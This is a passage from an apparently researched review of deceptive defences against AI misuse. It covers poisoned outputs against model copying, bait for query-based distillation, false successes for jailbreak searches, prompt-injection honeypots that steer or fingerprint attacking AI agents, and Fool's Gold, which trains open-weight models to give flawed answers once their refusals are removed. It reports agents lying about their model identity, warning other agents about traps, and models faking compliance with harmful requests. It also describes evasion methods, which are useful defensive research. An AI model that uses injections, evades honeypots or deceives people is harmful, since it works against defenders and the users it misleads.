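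Prediction poisoning treats the choice of a false answer as an optimisation problem with a limit on how false it may be. Let *y* be the list of true probabilities and *ỹ* the list that the service returns. Training on an answer moves the copy's parameters in some direction, and the defender wants that direction to be as wrong as possible. The service therefore chooses the *ỹ* that maximises

‖ *u*(*ỹ*) − *u*(*y*) ‖², where *u*(*y*) = *G*ᵀ*y* / ‖*G*ᵀ*y*‖

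subject to

Σ |*ỹₖ* − *yₖ*| ≤ *ε*

Each row of the matrix *G* corresponds to one class and gives the direction in which the copy would move if that class were the answer. *G*ᵀ*y* adds these rows, weighted by the probabilities, and dividing by its length leaves only the direction. The limit *ε* caps the total change to the answer, and this change can never exceed 2.

The defender cannot see the attacker's copy, so it calculates *G* on a stand-in model. A model with random, untrained parameters worked best. The defender tries each class as the sole answer, finds the one that would mislead the copy most, and mixes as much of it into the true answer as *ε* allows. In the cat example, suppose "fox" is the most misleading class.

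| Answer returned | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Poisoned, *ε* = 1 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

With the lower limit, a customer who reads only the top label still gets the right one, but with the higher limit the customer gets "fox" instead of "cat".

Most of the models' real answers were more confident than this, so fewer labels changed. On handwritten digits, the defence reduced the best copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the service's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. On bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's by two points. These small losses apply only to customers who use just the top label. To reduce the accuracy of the digit model's copy to below 80%, the service had to change its probabilities by a total of 0.95, nearly half the maximum.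 A customer who relies on the probabilities, for instance to decide which pictures a person should check, would be badly misled.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested ways attackers might evade the defence. Sending the same image repeatedly did not help, because the defence returns the same false answer each time. The best method was to discard the probabilities and train only on the top labels. This restored the copy to nearly its full accuracy when the defence never changed the top label. When the defence sometimes changed it, the copy of the ten-class photograph model was still 9 percentage points less accurate than it would have been without the defence.

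The part of the deception that still works after disclosure therefore also gives customers wrong answers. A defender can reduce this harm by choosing more carefully which queries get false answers. Copiers often send images unlike the ones the service was built for, and *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) gives incorrect answers mainly to those. In tests in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the strongest setting still reduced the protected model's accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1%. That paper also presents an attack that uses only labels, and reports that it evades both adaptive misinformation and prediction poisoning better than earlier attacks did. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) then found a way to disturb the copy's training more than prediction poisoning does.

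### Traps for those who copy language models

A language model returns text instead of a short list of probabilities, so a defender has to poison the wording. Antidistillation sampling, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2025, does this as the model chooses each word from several likely ones. It shifts the choice towards words that would do the most damage to another model trained on the text. Like prediction poisoning, it estimates the damage with a stand-in for the attacker's model. A larger shift harms the copy more but also makes the original model's answers less accurate.

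HoneypotNet, also from 2025, plants a backdoor in copies of a classifier. The defender adjusts the classifier's answers so that a model trained on them will misclassify any input containing a certain pattern. The copy may otherwise work well. Like a honeytoken, the backdoor is useful after the theft, because the defender can use the pattern to prove where the copy came from or to make it fail.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, June 2026) describes a defense that tries to waste the attacker's queries instead. It targets an attacker who has little money and chooses each question carefully. This attacker picks out the names and concepts in the last answer and asks next about whichever one the copy handles worst. The defender can therefore influence the next question by mentioning something unfamiliar.

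The bait is a set of 1,500 true but useless topics in each field, such as the ancient theory that the balance of four bodily fluids determines health. To check that a topic was useless, Dai and Dong trained a small model on 50 questions and answers about it and kept the topic only if the model's exam performance barely improved. The answer to each bait question mentions three other bait topics, so following one leads an attacker to more. Building a set cost about $5.

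The service gives each query a suspicion score,

*s* = 0.20 + 0.15*L* + 0.15*K* + min(0.35, 0.7(*t* + 1)/*B*)

*L* is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens (words or parts of words). *K* increases, up to a maximum of 1, if the query contains words such as "define" or "explain". *t* counts the earlier queries in the session, and *B* is the attacker's total budget. When the score exceeds 0.6, the service adds a sentence mentioning a bait topic to its normal answer.

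Dai and Dong protected GPT-4.1 and let the attacker train a much smaller model, with limits of 100 to 2,000 queries. In one test with 200 queries, about 90% of the queries sent after detection were about bait topics. The table compares the accuracy of the copies with the results for prediction poisoning.

| Defence and task | Queries | Original model | Copy, no defence | Copy, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
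| Prediction poisoning, handwritten digits | 50,000 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 69.8% |
| Prediction poisoning, bird species | 50,000 | 80.4% | 65.1% | 41.9% |
| Knowledge honeypot, medical questions | 500 | 78.0% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
| Knowledge honeypot, financial questions | 500 | 71.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| Knowledge honeypot, legal questions | 500 | 69.8% | 52.4% | 46.1% |

The honeypot's effect is modest for a defence that diverts most of the queries, presumably in part because the attacker starts with a model that already knows a good deal of medicine, finance and law. More queries also help the attacker. Dai and Dong measured how often the copy and the original gave the same answer to medical questions. The defence reduced this agreement by 11.3 points at 1,000 queries and by 8.1 at 2,000, when the attacker had begun to use up the bait.

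In the same experiments, HoneypotNet reduced agreement by an average of 1.6 points across five tests, compared with 6.2 for the knowledge honeypot. HoneypotNet's main purpose is to plant a backdoor in the copy, and agreement does not measure whether that succeeded.

An attacker who knows about the bait can ignore the suggestions and write the questions in advance. When the attacker's questions resembled those in the exam, the defence reduced agreement by only 0.9 points, with a margin of 1.1. However, following the answers is a good way to choose questions. An attacker who followed the bait still reached 54% agreement, compared with 47% for one who picked questions at random and faced no defence. Filtering out irrelevant answers backfired because the filter discarded useful answers along with the bait.

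Dividing the queries among several sessions was the most effective evasion, because the score resets in each one. With 500 queries in 20 sessions, the defence reduced agreement by 1.1 ± 1.4 points, so it may have had no effect.

The published scores do not fit the formula. With a budget of 500, no query before the 72nd in a session can score above 0.6, but Dai and Dong report detection at the fifth. They also give attackers an average score of 0.86, although the formula's maximum is 0.85. The results may come from a different version of the detector. A real defender would also have difficulty learning the value of *B*, the attacker's budget, because the attacker has no reason to reveal it.

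The mismatch also affects the evidence about honest users. Dai and Dong report no false alarms in 500 simulated sessions of 50 queries each, but by their own calculation a session of that length can score at most 0.57, which is too low to raise an alarm. A student who asked 100 long questions beginning with "define" or "explain" could reach 0.64 and be flagged. The harm would be small, because the student would still get the correct answer, followed by a true but irrelevant sentence, whereas prediction poisoning can give an honest customer the wrong answer.

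### Misleading people who try to defeat refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request that it would normally refuse. Many attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. A program writes a prompt, sends it to the model, and passes the reply to a second model that scores how close the prompt came to succeeding. The program then varies the best prompts and tests the new versions. An honest refusal helps this search by showing that a prompt failed, just as a refused exploit helps a network intruder.

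In 2026 researchers proposed sending attackers false signals instead. HoneyTrap answers suspected jailbreak attempts with deceptive replies, and defensive misdirection, a separate proposal, is meant to mislead automated searches. The attacker receives a reply that looks compliant but lacks the harmful content.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 prompts, of which 10 work, and the defence returns false successes for another 190. Only 5% of the apparent successes are real. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how easily they can check an answer. An attacker who asked for a working program can run it and discard failures within seconds, but one who asked for instructions they do not understand may not discover that the instructions are false until they have tried to follow them.

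The same problem affects measurements of these defences, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. A scoring program that counts every reply without a refusal as a successful attack will count decoys as failures of the defence. One that checks whether the content is harmful should count them as successes, but it may misclassify a convincing decoy as harmful or miss a reply that mixes false details with useful ones.

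An attacker who learns of the deception can no longer trust the first apparent success and has to score replies more carefully, which slows the search even if it does not prevent it. However, repeated queries may reveal which replies are decoys if the false details change from one reply to the next.

Misleading an honest user can do more harm than refusing one. A nurse who asks about a drug overdose and gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but one who gets a plausible false answer may act on it. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of honest prompts, the system would deceive about ten honest users for every attacker. A defender could deceive users only in the most suspicious conversations, but more attackers would then get ordinary refusals.

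### Traps for collectors of training data

Companies that train models collect text and pictures from the web with automated programs called crawlers, some of which ignore a website's instructions to stay away. If the site blocks such a crawler, its operator learns that it has been recognised and can return under another identity. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced an alternative called AI Labyrinth. When the tool detects unwanted crawling, it adds links to a series of pages written by a language model, and the crawler wastes time reading them.

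Like Dai and Dong's bait, these pages contain true statements unrelated to the site. Cloudflare chose real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Human visitors cannot see the links, so a visitor who follows several in a row is almost certainly a program, and Cloudflare uses this to recognise crawlers elsewhere. The maze therefore detects crawlers as well as delaying them. A designer who knows about the maze could make a crawler check whether a person would see a link before following it, but the crawler would then process each page more slowly. The maze does little harm to honest visitors, provided that search engines do not list the false pages.

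Nightshade protects pictures that a crawler has already taken. A University of Chicago group, including several researchers who had worked on trapdoors, developed it for artists who did not want companies to train image generators on their work. For example, it can alter a picture of a dog slightly so that a person still sees a dog but a model trained on it learns features of a cat. If a generator trains on enough of these pictures, it starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a generator's response to a single word.

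Nightshade's designers judged its changes to pictures mainly by whether people would notice them, but a company collecting pictures to train a model can use software to detect them. In 2025 other researchers built LightShed, a program that recognised pictures treated with Nightshade almost every time and could remove much of the alteration. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures, so the researchers could produce as many examples as they needed to train the detector. If a company uses such a program to discard treated pictures, the artist still gets what they wanted, because the company does not train on the work. If it cleans the pictures instead, it can train on them and the protection fails.

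A website can change its maze whenever crawlers learn to avoid it. Artists can treat new pictures with an improved version of Nightshade, but they cannot replace the copies that companies have already collected. Those companies can wait for a better detector before training on them.

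## Decoys for AI agents that break into computers

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on computers over many steps, and it can carry out an intrusion with little human help. A program called a harness runs each command the model chooses and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

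Everything the target computer returns, including text that a person would skip or never see, becomes part of the model's input. A defender can therefore write text addressed to the model, and the model may act on it. An agent also responds within seconds, so the defender has no time to type replies by hand as Cheswick did. The agent's observation budget is measured in tool calls. Each call costs the attacker a little money, and a call used on a decoy can't be used on the real target.

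### Planted instructions in 2024

A prompt injection is text that a model comes across during a task and follows as if its user had written it. Criminals can use one to hijack someone's AI assistant, such as by hiding instructions in a web page. In late 2024, two groups used prompt injections against attackers.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), of the non-profit Palisade Research, wanted to find out how often AI agents attacked computers on the open internet. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, they modified the honeypot Cowrie and planted messages in its login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. The messages addressed the reader as a language model and asked it to run a meaningless command before continuing. If the visitor complied, the researchers used another message to try to get it to reveal its original instructions. An ordinary attack script cannot understand such a request,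 but a person can, so they also timed the replies. In their laboratory, agents using GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the message and type.

Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, and the researchers identified eight possible AI agents. One visitor ran the planted command and had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another also complied but often took more than ten seconds to reply, which suggests a person. If an agent ignored the messages, the method would have counted it as a script, so the researchers may have missed some agents.

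*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system designed to stop agents as well as detect them. Mantis adds false services to a real computer, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a web page with an obvious flaw. After an agent breaks into one of these, the decoy's next reply contains an instruction for the agent, with formatting codes that hide it from human readers. The instruction is sent only after the break-in because the visitor has then shown hostile intent, and because the researchers found agents easier to steer once they had made some apparent progress.

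One kind of instruction sends the agent into a tarpit, in this case an endless fake file system whose directories have tempting names. Each level contains thousands of directories, which fill the model's input and increase the attacker's bill. Another kind makes the agent run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. This raises legal and ethical problems, partly because the computer may belong to another of the attacker's victims.

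The group tested three agent programs, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice computers with very easy flaws. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3%, and the planted instruction worked in about 95% of runs. The easy flaws made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could find the real flaw before it reached the decoy. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had botched its attack on the decoy and moved on without receiving the instruction.

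Pasquini and colleagues expected Mantis to work as long as models remained vulnerable to prompt injection. They also acknowledged that attackers who knew about Mantis could tell their agents to avoid its decoys.

### How newer models respond

To protect honest users, AI developers have since trained models to resist prompt injections. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), written by members of both groups, tested how this training affects attacking agents. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacked a false server that contained an instruction to report which model was attacking. In 30 runs, the agents sent 27 reports, but none gave the model's true name. The reports were blank or contained a placeholder or a false name.

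The instruction also exposed the honeypot. In the 21 runs examined for this, every agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 called the server a honeypot or a trap because of it. They continued attacking but told their operators, and one report included a warning for other agents. Ordinary servers almost never address a language model, so one such message can be enough to identify a decoy.

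The researchers had copied a published prompt injection word for word, and a new one might work better for a while. But a test of a wider range of planted items was also discouraging. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 items from earlier defences, including Mantis, before the attack. The items included instructions, false clues and tempting files. Four models each attacked 15 web applications that had real, published flaws, with three attempts at each application. The agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application without the planted items, and in 29 with them.

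The agents ignored six of the items because those items were unrelated to the attack in progress. They dropped five others after one or two checks, and the remaining two failed because the agents had already found an attack that worked.

How long planted instructions remain useful depends on AI developers, who have good reasons to train models to ignore them. The instructions may still catch an attacker who uses an old model, but they can reveal the honeypot to a newer model that ignores them. Training a model to ignore false facts is harder, because an agent has to read files and replies to find its way around an unfamiliar computer, and a convincing false file contains no instruction to ignore.

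### A decoy that grows during the attack

AgentSnare relies on false facts. A program in front of the real application advertises a maintenance login in places that attackers usually check, such as hidden comments in web pages. The login leads to a fake operating system, and AgentSnare creates most of its contents only when the agent looks for them.

When the agent opens a configuration file there, a small language model writes the contents, which might include the address of an internal database and a password for it. An ordinary program checks that the text suits the command, agrees with everything the agent has already seen and contains no real secrets. It then records the file, the database and the password as facts. If the agent opens the file again, the program shows it the same text without using the language model, and the password works on the fake database. Each new discovery must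 follow from what the agent is examining, so a configuration file can lead to a password but not to an unrelated flaw.

Wang and colleagues trained the small model by using a larger one to simulate an attacker. They generated several false results for each command, simulated what the attacker would do after each, and kept the result that led the attacker to explore the decoy the most.

The experiment compared AgentSnare with Cowrie, a honeypot whose replies are scripted, and HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses a language model to write its replies. All three had the same advertised login. The attacking models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, and each could make up to 200 tool calls per attempt.

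| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Calls that stayed in the decoy after first entry | Claims of success based on decoy evidence | Real targets exploited, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 |
| 13 items planted in advance | – | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 |

AgentSnare did not repair the applications or block any requests, so the agents could still reach the real flaws. However, they spent half their calls in the decoy and usually submitted false evidence as proof of success.

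Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 successes without a defence, so the result mostly concerns those two models. Even if the 29 pairings were independent, a defence with a 10% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures across them. Stronger models were available, such as GPT-6 Astra, which appears only in the paper's cost estimates.

The record of facts seems to matter as much as how well the replies are written. In a further test, agents using a different attacking model exploited 6 of the 15 applications when there was no defence. They exploited 4 when a capable language model wrote replies without the record, and 1 when it had the record. The full system, with its much smaller trained model, reduced this to 0. It also answered each command in about 0.16 seconds on a single graphics card, even with 32 attackers at once. Slow replies and high costs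 had been two of the main objections to honeypots driven by language models.

Another system, AgentTrap, places false web addresses beside the vulnerable one. It had a much smaller effect in a different test, reducing attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026).

It is also unclear how much decoys add to ordinary security measures, a question that *Optional Traps* (2026) raises. A company that knew about the flaws in Wang and colleagues' test could have repaired them instead of using decoys. AgentSnare would be most useful against attacks that exploit flaws the defender has not found.

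Wang and colleagues also tested a GPT-5.4 agent designed to watch for deception. It spent 39.6% of its calls in the decoy, about as many as an ordinary agent with the same model, but the share of its claims that relied on false evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. It exploited none of the 15 applications, but this is weak evidence of protection because it had exploited only three when they had no defence.

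Other honeypots may be much easier for a forewarned agent to recognise. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reported in September that agents prepared for deception recognised honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% for unprepared agents. Tests on unprepared agents, such as the tests of Mantis, are therefore a poor guide to how well a decoy will work once attackers expect it. However, agents do not always avoid a trap they recognise. In work by Prinos and colleagues, cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, agents continued to act on false evidence after identifying the trap.

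### Identifying the model behind an attack

A defender who knows which model and harness an attacker uses can look for the same combination in other attacks and test decoys against it. Careless attackers sometimes reveal this information. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, identified DeepSeek in one campaign from logs that the attacker had accidentally exposed.

*Say Shibboleth*, named after a biblical word whose pronunciation revealed a speaker's tribe, describes a way to learn which model an attacking agent uses from the attack itself. One of its decoy servers appears to hold access keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the visitor must state which model it uses. It must then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for reversing a change, to get the keys. These requests look like normal office procedure, and the keys give an agent a reason to comply.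 In the comparison with planted instructions, this method obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack.

Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. One agent using Grok 4.6 tried to open a session 123 times under 41 different names, not counting variants of the same name, and gave the true one only once. The researchers therefore compiled a list of common false names, such as those of retired models, and took the first name each agent gave that was not on the list. This identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they simply took the first name given.

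If an agent gives no usable name, the defender can examine its writing. A program counts sequences of two to five characters in the text, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and finds the known model whose writing is most similar. With 15 candidate models, this method was right 45% of the time on one server and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for a blind guess. Using the name when the agent gave a usable one, and the writing otherwise, was right 90% to 92% of the time.

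An agent's writing style becomes more important for identifying its model when attackers know about the method, because they can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues gave this instruction to agents running on six of the models, and the agents followed it in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%, but writing style still identified the model correctly 77% of the time. The test covered only one kind of attack, and the agents did not try to disguise their style.

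The harness has little influence on what the model writes, so identifying it requires other methods. One decoy server leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the harness gives up or moves on. Using this and similar tests, the researchers distinguished four harnesses with 92% accuracy.

The researchers expect each trap to become less effective as attackers learn about it, so they also automated the design of new ones. One AI agent designs a trap and others attack it. The system then asks the attackers whether they suspected a honeypot and uses their answers to revise the design.

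### Imitating exposed AI servers

Computers that run AI models have become targets too. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a program that does not require a login by default. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone can reach. Two groups set up honeypots in 2026 to see who was looking for them.

Both had to decide how to answer a visitor who sends the supposed model a question. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, call their rule "deception without inference". Their honeypot imitates 14 AI services and selects every reply from a stock written in advance. It never runs a model, because a real one would cost money and give visitors something to manipulate. It also never runs anything a visitor submits. The operating system blocks new outgoing connections, so an intruder who exploits an error in the honeypot cannot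 use it to attack other computers.

Because of the rule, anyone who asks a question with a checkable answer can discover that no model is answering. A typical question has only 40 to 60 stock replies, so a persistent visitor will also notice repetition.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot named Ollure that also runs no model. Its more flexible version can repeat a phrase on request and do simple sums, because visitors often test a server this way. Ollure also waits before replying, with delays based on measurements of a real Ollama server.

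InferD ran for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of the addresses (71%) sent a single request, and most requests were only for the home page or a list of available models. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a program that would have searched a real server for passwords and cloud access keys. InferD recorded the program without running it. A longer version arrived three days after the original, which suggests somebody was still developing it.

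Four copies of Ollure recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September. Most interactions were automated searches for servers and models. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, so the number of interactions is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Elzer and colleagues also recorded attempts to install cryptocurrency miners, inject prompts and use the supposed model as an agent.

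InferD can record a whole series of tool calls from an attacking agent, but it received little such traffic. It also offered false credentials, some with a unique marker that would reappear if an attacker passed the stolen material through a language model. Nobody used the credentials, and no marker reappeared.

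## A language model that gives false answers after its safeguards are removed

AgentSnare and the imitation AI servers run on computers that the defender controls. A developer who releases an open-weight language model gives up that control, because anyone can download the model, run it in private, change its parameters and discard any separate program that checks its answers. To deceive people who misuse the model, the developer therefore has to build the deception into the parameters.

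Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but publicly available edits to their weights remove the refusals and leave most of their abilities intact. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reporters did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that the refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model.

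Most defences try either to make a model's refusals harder to remove or to delete dangerous knowledge from the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization*, for example, gives the editing tool a decoy signal to remove in place of the refusals. Russinovich's defence, Fool's Gold, instead assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. The published model should refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave normally. Once its refusals are removed, it should answer dangerous requests fluently, but often with an error that makes the instructions fail.

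The defence does not have to falsify every answer. The main tests were in chemistry and biology, where following instructions takes time and money, so a model that is often wrong is of little use if the user cannot tell which answers are false.

Some models already fake harmful answers without being trained to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and pretending to comply. Many pretended, but others almost never did, and even models from the same developer differed. Fool's Gold tries to produce this behaviour deliberately, and only in models whose refusals have been removed.

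### Training one model to behave in two ways

The training starts from a set of false answers. Russinovich collects dangerous requests from public safety tests and keeps those the original model always refuses. He removes the refusals from a private copy of the model, records its answers and keeps the ones a judging model rates as competent. The same copy then rewrites each answer with one critical detail changed, such as a quantity, a time or the order of the steps. The topic, tone, length and other details should stay the same. Automatic checks reject rewrites that contain a disclaimer or another giveaway, or whose error would not make the procedure fail.

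The copy writes the false answers itself so that they stay close to its usual style. Each answer has one fixed error because a false value that recurs can win a vote among repeated answers.

The model then has to learn to give these answers only after refusal removal. During training, a program can switch a simulation of refusal removal on or off. With the simulation on, the model learns the false answers. With it off, the model learns to keep refusing dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones as the original did. The training minimises the average of

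−log *A*(*d*) − log *R*(*r*) + 2 · KL(*R* ‖ *R*₀)

*A*(*d*) is the probability that the model gives the false answer *d* with the simulation on, and *R*(*r*) is the probability that it gives its original refusal *r* with the simulation off. The term containing each probability is large when the probability is low and zero when it is 1. The last term compares the model's answers to harmless requests with those of the original model, *R*₀, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. This stage lasts 300 steps, and the program updates the simulation every 100 steps because the model changes as it learns.

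After the first stage, the altered model still gives many usable answers, since it has kept the knowledge behind them. The second stage uses preference optimisation, a method that shows a model two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely. Russinovich removes the refusals from the partly trained model, collects 16 answers to each training request and has the judging model check them all. He then pairs flawed answers with usable ones and marks the flawed ones as preferred. With the simulation on, the training minimises

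−log σ(0.1 · [Δ(flawed) − Δ(usable)])

where Δ is how much the logarithm of an answer's probability has risen compared with a frozen copy of the model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result falls as the flawed answer gains on the usable one. The terms that protect refusals and harmless answers stay in force. Each round lasts 550 steps, and there can be up to eight rounds. Training stops earlier if a round hardly increases the share of flawed answers, leaves too few usable ones to learn from, or makes the published model too reluctant to answer harmless requests.

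Preference optimisation also reinforces anything else the flawed answers have in common. Without a filter, it made recognisable wording more common, which would have helped attackers spot the flawed answers. Excluding answers with such wording from the preferred group limited them to 1.7% of the output.

Neither stage is enough by itself. When Russinovich skipped the first stage, only 4.7% of one altered model's answers were flawed. The first stage alone produced more flawed answers, but attackers could then recover most of the true procedures by voting.

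### A harmless test of the mechanism

A model trained in the ordinary way to give false answers might still give them after its refusals are removed, in which case simulating the attack during training would add nothing. To test this, Russinovich replaced the false answers with a harmless marker word and trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to begin their answers with it. He simulated the attack while training one version but not the other, and used the same terms in both training objectives to protect normal behaviour. He trained each version three times from different random starting points and tested it on 101 new requests.

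| Training | Average probability of the marker before refusal removal | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| With the simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Without it | 78.31% | 0.14% |

Removing refusals suppressed a habit the model had learned through ordinary training, but triggered one it had learned while refusal removal was simulated. The removal used in the test was independent of the simulation, so the model had not simply memorised one particular edit. However, the experiment covered only one model, and the habit was producing a fixed word, which is much easier than inventing plausible errors in answers to new questions. The experiment therefore does not establish that the same contrast holds for false answers.

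### How often the answers were flawed

The main experiment covered eight models from five families. For each model, Russinovich worked out a new attack on the defended version and confirmed that the attack had removed the refusals before he assessed the quality of the answers. This prevented him from counting a failed attack as a success for the defence.

GPT-4.1 judged the answers, checking three to seven critical details in each and scoring the answer by the weakest. An answer has a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The table shows the share of answers with a fatal flaw after refusal removal. The first three columns of figures come from requests that the models were not trained on but he used to choose between versions. The last column comes from requests he did not use for that choice.

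| Model | Undefended | Defended | Difference, in points | Defended, separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 71.3 | 92.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 83.9 | 78.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | 27.4 | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | 58.5 | 70.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% | 55.3 | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% | 41.2 | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 37.8 | 51.5% |
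| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% | 6.6 | 22.5% |

To pass, a model had to give answers with fatal flaws at least 40% of the time after refusal removal. Before refusal removal, it had to refuse at least 85% of dangerous requests, lose no more than two percentage points on a school mathematics test, and refuse harmless requests at most 10 points more often than the original model. Seven models passed and Qwen3.5-9B failed. Two of the passes are uncertain because the estimated increase in refusals of harmless requests was 8.5 points, with a margin of error that extended past the 10-point limit. The undefended gpt-oss-20b was already above the 40% threshold, and on the separate requests the defence added only 13.5 points to its share of flawed answers.

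A standard automatic grader, which rates how useful an answer appears, scored the false answers about as highly as genuine ones. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the defended model's average score was within 0.18 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet among answers scoring 0.5 or more, those from defended models were between 1.3 and 44 times as likely to have a fatal flaw. The ratio was highest for gemma-4-31B, where the share of flawed answers rose from 2% to about 87%. The defended Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the undefended version, so an attacker who relied on the grader would have preferred the defended model.

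The deception does not affect someone who jailbreaks the published model, which is easier than changing its parameters to remove the refusals. On Qwen3-14B, a set of jailbreaks defeated the refusals 98% of the time, and 19% of the answers were flawed, about the same share as for the original model. The defence is designed this way because a model that gave false answers even before its refusals were removed would endanger its ordinary users.

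### Checking the judge

These results depend on how well GPT-4.1 recognises fatal flaws. To test this, Russinovich gave 140 answers to an expert in chemical and biological hazards, who did not know GPT-4.1's ratings. The expert could not decide about 39. Of the remaining 101, GPT-4.1 had rated 49 as fatally flawed, and the expert agreed on 85.7% of these. The expert also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the 52 answers that GPT-4.1 had passed.

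If the judge calls a share *m* of a model's answers flawed, the expert's figures imply that the true share is about

0.857*m* + 0.404(1 − *m*)

For Qwen3-14B, this lowers the defended model's share from 90% to 81% and raises the undefended model's from 19% to 49%, so the gain from the defence falls from 71 points to 32. The formula multiplies every such gain by 0.857 − 0.404, or about 0.45, so a gain of 27 points for gpt-oss-20b becomes 12. Russinovich likewise reports that recalibration roughly halves the gains but leaves them positive. The undefended models are also less reliable than they first appeared, so an attacker loses less to the deception.

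The formula assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with both versions of a model, which seems wrong. The judge missed 17 of the 22 flaws that the expert found in undefended answers, but only 6 of the 39 in defended ones. If the judge misses flaws mainly in undefended answers, the recalibrated gains may still be too high.

In a direct comparison on Qwen3-14B, the expert judged pairs of answers without knowing which came from the defended model. In 28 pairs, the expert found exactly one answer fatally flawed, and in 22 of these it was the defended model's. A split this uneven is unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.004), but the result was not significant when the analysis used only the first-seen answers (*p* = 0.28).

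A second judge, GPT-5.5, confirmed 78 of 85 fatal flaws and was stricter than GPT-4.1 about the other answers. Both judges come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. Russinovich also tried Anthropic's Claude, but it refused to rate so much of the material that the test did not meet his requirements. The checks support a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

By early October 2026, no independent replication or detailed reply seems to have appeared. Outsiders would find an exact replication difficult because Russinovich is withholding the false answers and the trained models, which contain dangerous material even where the procedures fail. He plans to share his code and numerical results.

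### Asking the same question 64 times

An attacker who runs the model in private can ask for many answers and choose among them. Russinovich had Qwen3-14B answer each request four times, then tried picking one answer at random, picking the one that agreed best with the others, and letting another language model choose. With each method, the chosen answer was free of fatal flaws at most 18% of the time. Even an attacker who could always recognise a sound answer would have found one among the four for at most 27% of requests.

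Combining answers works better than choosing one. The attacker collects 64 answers, takes the most common value for each critical detail and puts these values together. This can produce a correct procedure even if every answer contains an error, as long as the errors differ.

| Defended model | Requests with a complete, correct procedure after 64 answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3% (2 of 24) | 0% to 21% |
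| gemma-4-31B | 25% (6 of 24) | 8% to 42% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% (15 of 24) | – |

With only 24 requests per model, the first two figures are very imprecise. They may also be too low, because the test compared each detail with a single reference procedure. When Russinovich examined details that the test had counted as failures, about 40% belonged to a coherent alternative method.

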